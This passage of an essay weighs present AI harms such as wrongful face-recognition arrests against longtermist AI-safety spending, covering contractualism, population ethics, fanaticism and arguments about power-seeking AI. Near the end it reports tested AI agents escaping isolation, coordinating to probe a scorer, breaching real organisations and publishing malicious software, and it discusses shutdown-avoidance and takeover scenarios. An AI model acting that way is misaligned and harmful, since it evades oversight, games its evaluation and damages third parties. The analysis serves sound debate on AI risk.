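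Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be an absolute limit of this kind, but think people in rich countries are nowhere near it. That is a reasonable answer to a donor who worries about having to give away everything. It helps less with the prisoner, because they also accept that it may always be permissible for a parent to save her own child, whatever is at stake for everyone else. If so, some claims hold even when the stakes are astronomical, and Greaves and MacAskill need to explain why the prisoner's cannot be one of them. They could say that a parent has a special relationship with her child and the donor has none with the prisoner. A contractualist would answer that the prisoner doesn't need one, since the donor must be able to justify her choice to him as much as to anyone else.

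### Identified and statistical victims

Unlike the 800 people, the prisoner has a name. In a 1968 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that strangers will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation. He thought few people would give money to save the unknown patients who will die if a state cuts the taxes that pay for its hospitals. Economists now call such unknown people statistical lives.

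Psychologists have since found the same tendency in experiments. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more than twice as much when an appeal named and pictured one hungry girl as when it gave statistics about millions of hungry people. Teaching people about this tendency made them give less to the girl and no more to the millions. Small and Loewenstein had found earlier that people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen, even if they knew nothing about that person.

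A photograph can make a donor feel more sympathy for a prisoner without changing how bad a year in jail is. If a known face were the only reason to favour the prisoner, the donor should try to ignore it. Frick thinks there is also a real moral difference between knowing that somebody will die and knowing that a particular person will die. When one person is certain to bear all the harm from a policy, nobody can tell him that it was a good bet for him. The donor can recognise this even if he knows the person only by a case number.

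Rüger thinks this still gives too much importance to what people happen to know. In one of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the hostages. Full health is worth 10 and life with the injuries 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, a contractualist must save her, because death is so much worse than disfigurement.

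Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. The first option is better for everyone ex ante, so Frick would have to let the villain kill Zeta simply because nobody can see her. Rüger finds it absurd that opaque glass should matter, and it is hard to disagree.

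*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) proposes using the objective risk each person faces instead of the risk as it appears with limited information. Zeta is certain to die if the villain shoots at the weak box, whether or not anybody knows she is in it, so her complaint stays strong. This seems to solve the problem, but it requires facts about risk that do not depend on what anyone knows, and Rüger doubts that there are any.

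The disagreement matters for people whom AI has not harmed yet. At least 16 Americans are known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match, or about 1 in 20 million. Even if each had spent a year in jail, the average American's share would be under two seconds. Judged ex ante, the complaints supporting a campaign to restrict the technology are therefore weaker than those supporting the project that adds nearly three minutes to everyone's life. Critics who rely on Frick can defend a man already in jail, but they will struggle to defend the next person who is wrongly arrested. They will also find it harder to explain why a city owes that person anything afterwards, since he had only a tiny complaint against the policy beforehand. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes this last criticism of ex ante contractualism.

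Judging ex post suits these critics better. If police keep using the technology carelessly, they will almost certainly jail another innocent person, who will have a strong complaint even though nobody can name him today. But many more unnamed people have strong complaints too. A malaria net reduces each child's risk of death only slightly, yet a charity that hands out enough nets can be confident of saving some children. Since a child's death is worse than a year in jail, a donor who judges ex post would buy the nets before paying the prisoner's lawyer.

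## Whether the astronomical figures can be trusted

A donor who is happy to add up everyone's benefits may still doubt that the total for the far future is astronomical. On the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10^14 future lives, $100 of AI safety work saves 100 lives, while $100 of malaria nets saves 0.025. An objection would have to shrink the AI safety figure by a factor of 4,000 to make the two equal. On their main estimate, the factor is 40 trillion. Malaria nets stand in here for help to people alive now because nobody has a comparable figure for preventing wrongful arrests.

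### People who may never exist

Nearly all of those 10^14 people are merely possible. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if they never exist, because that would be worse for nobody. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the classic defence of this view in 1973, and many people share at least part of it. Few couples, for example, think they have a duty to have a child just because the child would be happy.

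Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to suffer terribly throughout a short life. Philosophers use "the asymmetry" for the view that misery is a reason against creating someone but happiness is no reason in favour. Suppose that 10^14 people will live if humanity survives, and that one in a million of them, or 100 million people, will have a life of unrelieved misery. If the happy lives count for nothing, they can't make up for the terrible ones. On this view, apart from the harm to people already alive, it would be better for humanity to die out. Beckstead tests asymmetric views on a choice of this kind, between a mostly good future and extinction, and counts the result against them.

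Defenders can avoid that result by saying that happy lives can offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that. Extinction would then be neither good nor bad for the unborn. This is a reasonable repair, though it makes the view no more appealing to someone who already thinks an empty world would be a tragedy.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about possible people. They reply that AI could also ruin a future in which a great many people exist either way. An authoritarian government that built superintelligence first could use AI police to crush every rebellion, and its leader could hand power to an AI successor that shared his goals and never died. Preventing this would benefit whoever lived later. The strictest person-affecting views imply otherwise, because different people would be born under a different government,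 so nobody would be worse off than she would otherwise have been. But by the same reasoning, people born in 2200 could not complain about a climate we had wrecked, which is hard to believe.

If only people alive today count, $100 of AI safety work saves 0.008 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, and the same amount spent on bed nets saves three times as many. If one in a thousand of the AI catastrophes avoided would have been a lasting tyranny over 10^14 people, and sparing someone a life under it counts as saving a life, the figure for AI safety rises to about 0.1, four times that for bed nets. Person-affecting views therefore remove most of the longtermist's advantage, and the rest depends on a scenario for which there is very little evidence.

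### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Critics compare this to a donor who funds a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the future instead of helping a prisoner.

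Rejecting fanaticism is the obvious answer, but it is difficult to do consistently. Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny probability of a vast enough good can outweigh any certain modest good. Beckstead, who defines it in terms of infinitely good outcomes, argues that rejecting it conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious. A series of trades shows the difficulty. A rescuer can save one person for certain, and someone offers her a 90% chance of saving ten instead. She accepts, and he offers an 81% chance of saving 100. Each trade multiplies the number of people by ten and the chance by 0.9, so each looks like an improvement. After 150 trades she has about a 1 in 7 million chance of saving 10^150 people, and will almost certainly save nobody. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said he would keep taking bets much like these.

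To stop, she has to refuse a trade, passing up ten times as many lives to keep a slightly better chance. Beckstead calls theories that allow a refusal "timid" and theories that require accepting every trade "reckless". Timid theories also violate his assumption of Period Independence, so whether to take a risk on Earth could depend on how many happy people once lived in a distant galaxy.

Beckstead admits he has no solution. He recommends that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", because we know of no consistent set that does better. This leaves his main thesis open to challenge, since another philosopher could apply the same principles just as tastefully and refuse to risk present lives for the sake of the next billion years.

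Greaves and MacAskill also say that their assumption about very small probabilities "may be essential" to their argument. Their main estimate depends on a very small chance that people will settle the galaxy, though the estimate of 10^14 lives does not. The chance that a particular gift makes a difference can also be very small. People wear seat belts against smaller risks than the 1 in 100,000 that $1 billion would remove, but a gift of $100 would remove only one in a trillion.

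Some philosophers would ignore chances below a threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. By his rule, even a government could ignore the chance that spending $1 billion on AI safety would make a difference. With a threshold of one in a million, the government would have to count that chance, but a donor with $100 would still ignore the smaller chance that her gift would matter. She should buy bed nets instead, which give her a 1 in 40 chance of saving a child. But ten million donors who reasoned this way would together turn down the same $1 billion project that the government would have to consider. So this objection restores the priority of present harms for people making small gifts, but does so much less clearly for states and large foundations.

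### What one safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should count possible people and reason by expected value. He argues that the total expected value is still modest if humanity is in as much danger as many longtermists believe. He uses a risk of 20% a century, slightly above Ord's one in six.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

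v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life, however long Earth stays habitable. Now suppose an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't change the risk in later centuries.

- The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
- Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r.
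- The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

With r at 20% and f at 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Surviving the century is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 0.8 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. With r at 2%, surviving is worth 50v, but removing a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

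Pessimism lowers the estimated gain more when an act cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, as in Greaves and MacAskill's figures. The gain is then the cut multiplied by v/r. In their example, $100 cuts the risk by 10^-12, so with ten billion lives a century and r at 20%, it saves 10^-12 × 5 × 10^10 = 0.05 lives, only twice as many as spending it on bed nets. Bostrom valued a cut of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. On the same assumptions it is worth 500 lives, and the 26,000 families in the Dutch benefits scandal outnumber those by more than fifty to one.

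Present harms do not always take priority in this model, though. If a donor raises Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe to 10%, and agrees that $1 billion would avert one catastrophe in 100, she would expect to save 5 lives per $100, or 200 times as many as by funding bed nets. That advantage is no longer astronomical, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the one-in-100 figure is right.

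Longtermists may object that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad finds that this growth helps less than they might hope if the risk stays high. If the value of a century rises in proportion to time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v, where v is the value of the present century. If value rises with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. If it rises with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the gain is about 60v. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would gain only five-ninths of v.

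### Whether the danger will pass

These numbers are small because the models assume that the risk never falls. At 20% a century, humanity has about a 1 in 10 chance of lasting another thousand years. Many longtermists believe that we are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, technology has advanced faster than our ability to manage it, and humanity will be fairly safe once that ability catches up. The table shows how many centuries of human life it would be worth, on this view, to cut this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

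| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad writes that the figure of 160 corresponds to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives it for 0.01%. Either way, the danger has to be brief and the period after it almost completely safe. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if she survives, should spend heavily on staying alive. If she faces that risk every day for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

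Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are inconclusive. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that uniting the largest countries would multiply the number of people each government acts for by twenty at most, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer because extra consumption matters less to them. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century, and a superintelligence that had conquered Earth would probably conquer the colonies too.

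Some longtermists expect advanced AI itself to end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves out this reason, though it matters most in a dispute about AI, and says in a footnote that the question is too large for his paper. This is a real gap, but longtermists will find it awkward to fill, because an authority strong enough to keep humanity safe for a million years could also impose the permanent tyranny that Greaves and MacAskill fear.

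Doubt about whether the danger will pass helps longtermists more than it helps Thorstad. If the danger ended with this century and the risk then fell to 0.01% per century, survival would bring an expected 10,000 more centuries, or 10^14 lives. A donor who gave this only a 1% chance of being true would still expect $100 of AI safety work to save about one life, 40 times as many as the same money spent on bed nets. To put work on present harms on an equal footing, Thorstad would need to show that such a future is very improbable, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

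### Later centuries, other dangers and fewer births

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also criticises specific longtermist calculations. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because he multiplies it by all the lives of the next billion years, as if it reduced the risk that humanity fails to survive that whole period. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, a constant risk would have to be about two in a million per century. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than pessimists think the risk is now, and no generation can achieve it alone. If people today run a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million, the next hundred thousand generations would have to run no risk at all.

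This criticism also depends on whether there is a time of perils. If later risks were going to be negligible anyway, a small cut in this century's risk would raise humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by nearly the same amount, and Bostrom's calculation would be about right.

Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their three models gave between $31 and $1,600, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% a century and supposes that the money lowers biological risk only this century. The cost then rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Even the most favourable of the three models, whose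 estimates started at 12.5 cents, then gives $250 or more. The same correction applies to AI safety, because people who survive advanced AI may still die in a pandemic.

Finally, Thorstad says that longtermists ask how many people Earth could support when they should ask how many it is likely to have. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries they have too few to replace the population. He cites two chapters from *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). In one, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born from now on. With 30 billion future people, the $100 in Greaves and MacAskill's example would save 0.03 lives, almost the same as $100 spent on bed nets. In the other, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that wars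 and famines in the coming decades could lead to the loss of a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would. Preventing them would then be a serious competing priority to preventing extinction.

Of Thorstad's three corrections, the one based on projected population most strengthens the case for prioritizing present people, since it doesn't require pessimism about extinction. But nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years with much confidence. A 1% chance that the population instead stays at ten billion for a million years adds 10^12 expected lives, over 30 times the whole projection. The number of digital minds, if people can make them, would not depend on birth rates. Even if the projection were right, AI's present victims would not be the next priority, because Thorstad thinks that raising the birth rate could then matter at least as much as preventing extinction.

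### Not knowing which way an act will push

All these calculations depend on donors knowing whether they are making the future better or worse. Philosophers who doubt that donors can know this call the problem cluelessness. Thorstad suggests that by driving down the street he might run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and he cannot say which would be better. Greaves and MacAskill answer that accidents like these cancel out in expectation, whereas money for AI safety has an intended effect. They think it too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

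Spending on AI safety can certainly backfire. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation that "The Case for Strong Longtermism" names as focusing on AI risk, granted $30 million to OpenAI, partly to influence how safely it worked. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its competitors hurried to catch up. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm. But the odds of helping and harming would have to be almost exactly even for bednets to save more lives per dollar. If a grant had a 51% chance of lowering the risk and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the estimate of 100 lives saved per $100 would fall to two, still 80 times the figure for bednets.

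A deeper worry is that nobody can put sensible numbers on such chances. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. These people would not have thought to hasten the scientific revolution, and they might have spread Christianity by violence instead. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can only do what is reasonable given what we know, and that their figures already allow for what they may have missed.

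They have "some sympathy" with the complaint that the figures are arbitrary, and they describe what a donor would have to believe to favour bed nets over AI safety. She could accept 10^14 future people if she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and thought that $1 billion would avert only one such catastrophe in 100,000. AI safety work would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. If she doubted only the effect of the spending and kept the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the work would save 0.1 lives per $100, still four times as many as bed nets.

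Thorstad thinks his corrections make cluelessness worse, because if longtermists overlooked three factors that changed their results by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others. The argument is fair, but it also applies to his own figures, since the next factor somebody notices might make the future more valuable.

Cluelessness does not by itself favour present victims. A donor who can't tell whether AI safety work improves the far future can't tell whether freeing a prisoner does either. To choose the prisoner, she needs a principle that she may act on the effects she can foresee when she can't predict the distant ones. Most people live by something like this, and if it is right, present harms count in full again. A longtermist might prefer to wait. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research on what would help, or investing money until a better opportunity appears. Money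 invested this way would not help somebody in jail in 2026, but it could grow a great deal. They point out that the fund Benjamin Franklin set up for Boston with £1,000 in 1790 held almost $5 million two centuries later.

### Doubts about power-seeking AI

A donor might also accept that the future could be vast but doubt that AI threatens it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says the stakes include "the relative priority of immediate versus distant harms from artificial intelligence". He criticizes the familiar argument that advanced AI systems will seek power over us. He accepts that power would help them and that they may pursue some of it. But the argument depends on the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because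 he also cares about other people and the law.

Joe Carlsmith, who restates the argument in *Essays on Longtermism*, replies in effect that we may fail to give AI systems such scruples. He thinks it will be much harder to build systems that share our aims than ones that merely look good enough to use. Thorstad answers that a system can have slightly wrong aims, such as valuing green tea too highly, without endangering anyone. The known examples of badly wrong aims come mostly from simple programs, such as one that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is, as he admits, far from the best model, and a system that answers a question well may still behave badly when it works alone for days with access to other computers.

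Thorstad has a better reply to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They proved, roughly, that if we shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, most shuffles favour keeping options open, which includes not being switched off. Thorstad replies that we can't infer how likely any shuffle is from how many there are. There are many ways for him to harm an old lady at a road crossing and only a few to help her, but that does not make him likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would go there and never leave.

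Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments have not established the danger, which is a weaker claim than that the danger is small. Suppose he persuaded a donor to lower her estimate of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.001%. With 10^14 lives at stake, $100 of AI safety work would still save one life, 40 times as many as $100 spent on nets. If she also accepted his simplest model with a 20% risk from all sources, the $100 would save only 0.0005 lives, and nets would be 50 times better. She might then fund pandemic preparation instead of helping people whom AI has already harmed, but Greaves and MacAskill's case for pandemic work relies on the same long future.

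## The case for AI safety that counts only people alive today

A donor can reject every calculation about future generations and still worry about AI. If advanced systems may kill people who are already alive, preventing that is an ordinary way of saving lives, whether or not possible people count and however long humanity will last. Safety-aligned writers use this reply more than any other. Because it doesn't count astronomical future populations, it needs a fairly high probability of catastrophe.

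### Leaving out the year 30,000

The blogger Scott Alexander thought that effective altruists were making their own case needlessly hard. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, told readers under about 50 that AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. With a danger that close, he saw little sense in first asking people how much they cared about their descendants in the year 30,000. Leaving the descendants out would also direct objections to the question he thought mattered most, whether there is really a high chance that we will all die soon. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made much the same point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

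Two months before Alexander's post, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, reduced the case to two claims in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He said it was enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Nanda has some sympathy for person-affecting views, gives people alive today much more weight than people in the distant future, and does not really call himself a longtermist. He says none of this changes what he should work on. He grants that both claims are strange, and that the arguments about future generations may matter much more for anyone who rejects them.

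Alexander admits that counting only people alive today can lead to different choices than longtermism. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist much prefers to prevent the war. He thinks such choices almost never come up. By his arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He expects that spending the $30 million on preventing extinction could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

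On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $30 million would lower the risk by 3 in 10 million, less than a third of the reduction Alexander's argument requires.

### What a government should pay

Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. Each of the 340 million people in the United States is then 1 in 1,000 less likely to die in it, so the programme averts 340,000 American deaths in expectation. Someone with 50 years left to live gains about 18 days on average, which gives them a much stronger claim under contractualism than a gain of three minutes would.

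Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the calculation more cautiously. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world population is under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might not arrive for ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

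Shulman and Thornley expect the measures they recommend to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if people born later are not counted. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

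Their risk figures come mostly from Ord. His estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and a full-scale nuclear war (5%) combine to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the risk per decade. A sceptic who put the total at 0.1% a decade would have to believe that the package could eliminate the risk to expect the same cut.

There is little evidence that the spending would work. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The thought experiment explains what a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk means, but it gives someone who doubts the figure no further reason to accept it.

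The itemised proposals total about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The case for the pandemic spending rests on past events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. There is no such record for AI, but $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

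Shulman and Thornley agree with the critics that longtermism can ask too much of the living. They say that a government guided by strong longtermism would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for minuscule reductions in existential risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, and they want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. They claim that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as strong longtermism would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further one adds less. That is plausible for AI research and disease monitoring, but less so for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so governments would fund them only if voters were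 willing to pay for the sake of future people.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of AI risk are higher now than the 1% Nanda thought sufficient. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander points out that most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that firms invented the danger to sell products or distract from nearer harms.

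In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. That is about ten times the risk per decade that Ord's one in ten per century implies. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and people to make it safe, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, as the Greek news site Dnews reports in *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*

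These figures are hard to combine. Hubinger's figure is for everybody dying. Amodei's phrase could cover much less severe outcomes, and people who have permanently lost power over their future may still be alive. That difference matters when the argument is about saving lives. Researchers' forecasts are also fragile. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted the answers by an implausible amount.

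Others think the danger is remote. The Mint column *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* (September 2026) calls the probability of extinction and the path to it "deeply uncertain", and recommends worrying first about cybersecurity, privacy and people's ability to think for themselves. It quotes Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, who expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve and doubts that AI agents will become much better than humans. Thorstad's objections to the argument that AI will seek power are also reasons to think the danger is remote. But someone who is deeply uncertain about the probability of extinction should find it hard to rule out 1%.

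It is even less clear whether money can lower the risk. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Safety researchers take this as a reason to spend more. A critic could answer that if researchers themselves say this after ten years of work, they haven't shown what another billion dollars would achieve.

### Where AI's present victims would rank

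Suppose a lawyer who charges $20,000 can spare an innocent person a year in jail, and that we count a year in jail as a full year of life lost. The table compares this with other ways of buying a year of life. It counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and assumes that those who survive a catastrophe have 40 years left on average and a child saved from malaria has 60.

| Use of the money | Cost per year of life | Times cheaper than the lawyer |
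|---|---|---|
| Lawyer for one prisoner | $20,000 | 1 |
| The $400 billion package, with a 0.1-point cut in risk | $2,000 | 10 |
| The same package, with a 0.5-point cut | $400 | 50 |
| AI safety, if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% | $310 | 65 |
| Malaria nets | $70 | 300 |
| AI safety, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% | $3 | 6,000 |

Both AI safety rows use Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in a hundred. Paying for the prisoner's lawyer still ranks last, but the largest gap here is a factor of 6,000, whereas on their main estimate of the future population AI safety would be about eight million billion times cheaper than the lawyer. Nets are cheaper than everything except AI safety at a 10% risk, so a donor who counts only people alive today and thinks the risk is small should fund nets rather than the lawyer or safety research.

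With gaps of this size, a cheap reform can do more good per dollar than catastrophe prevention. If the Dutch benefits scandal harmed each of the 26,000 families as much as losing one year of life, preventing it would have been worth $52 million at $2,000 per year of life, or about $10 million at $400. An independent audit of the tax authority's scoring model might well have cost less, though the model caused only part of the harm. At $3 per year of life, preventing the whole scandal would be worth only about $80,000, and the audit would probably do less good per dollar than catastrophe prevention. The ranking therefore depends on the same disputed probability as the rest of the argument.

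A government also doesn't have to choose between causes as a donor does. Under cost-benefit analysis it should fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, and a rule against arresting people on a face-recognition match alone could easily pass that test alongside spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley want the analysis to include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice has already done this when estimating the benefits of preventing prison rape, and has appealed to what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay ten cents a year to prevent wrongful arrests like Williams's, that would justify spending $33 million a year. The sum would reflect how much the public minded the injustice, which a simple total of suffering leaves out. But it would shrink if the public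 stopped caring, even though Williams's claim against Detroit would be unchanged.

Laws aimed at catastrophe can leave out AI's present victims even when those laws count only living people. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a polemic from October 2026, attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports because it would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Zeteo's claim that this amounts to permission to kill up to 50 people is unfair, because other laws can still punish smaller harms. But a law with that threshold would do nothing for people jailed after false matches, because police jail them one at a time.

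### When AI agents broke into real companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to work out how the test's scorer operated.

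Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

These intrusions match both sides' concerns. They happened to real organisations, and people can object to them without a theory of future people. They also involved agents that escaped their developers' control, coordinated with one another and pursued a goal nobody had given them, as safety researchers had predicted for years. Mint's advice to worry about cybersecurity before extinction is harder to follow when the same systems raise both worries. The intrusions also count against the view of the ethics researchers who, by Bristow and colleagues'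 account, thought uncontrollable agents very unlikely any time soon.

They are much weaker evidence that extinction is coming. Breaking into a company to understand a test falls far short of the permanent disempowerment that Thorstad doubts, and a badly configured test is a human mistake that people can correct. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

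Some remedies would address both camps' concerns, such as outside inspection of how companies isolate their agents, or a duty to compensate the organisations they break into. Neither would have helped Robert Williams, in whose case Detroit police trusted a weak match from a program that did nothing on its own, or the Kenyan labellers, who suffered from what an employer asked them to read. These incidents weaken the distinction between present and future harm more than the distinction between harm from careless institutions and harm from uncontrolled agents.

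### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that reasoning about astronomical numbers of future minds is itself a danger to people alive today. A utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible, in any kind of mind, may conclude that vast numbers of happy AI systems would be worth more than humanity. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. If the utilitarian thought this would deprive future AI systems of too much wellbeing, she might release a system capable of taking over and accept some risk of human extinction, even without wanting anyone to die.

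Hendrycks calls the influence of such people at AI companies an "insider threat". His evidence is mixed. He quotes writers who argue for handing control to AI systems that reflect well on morality, which at least shows that the idea has supporters. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks also lists leading employees' personal ties to effective altruism, but he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

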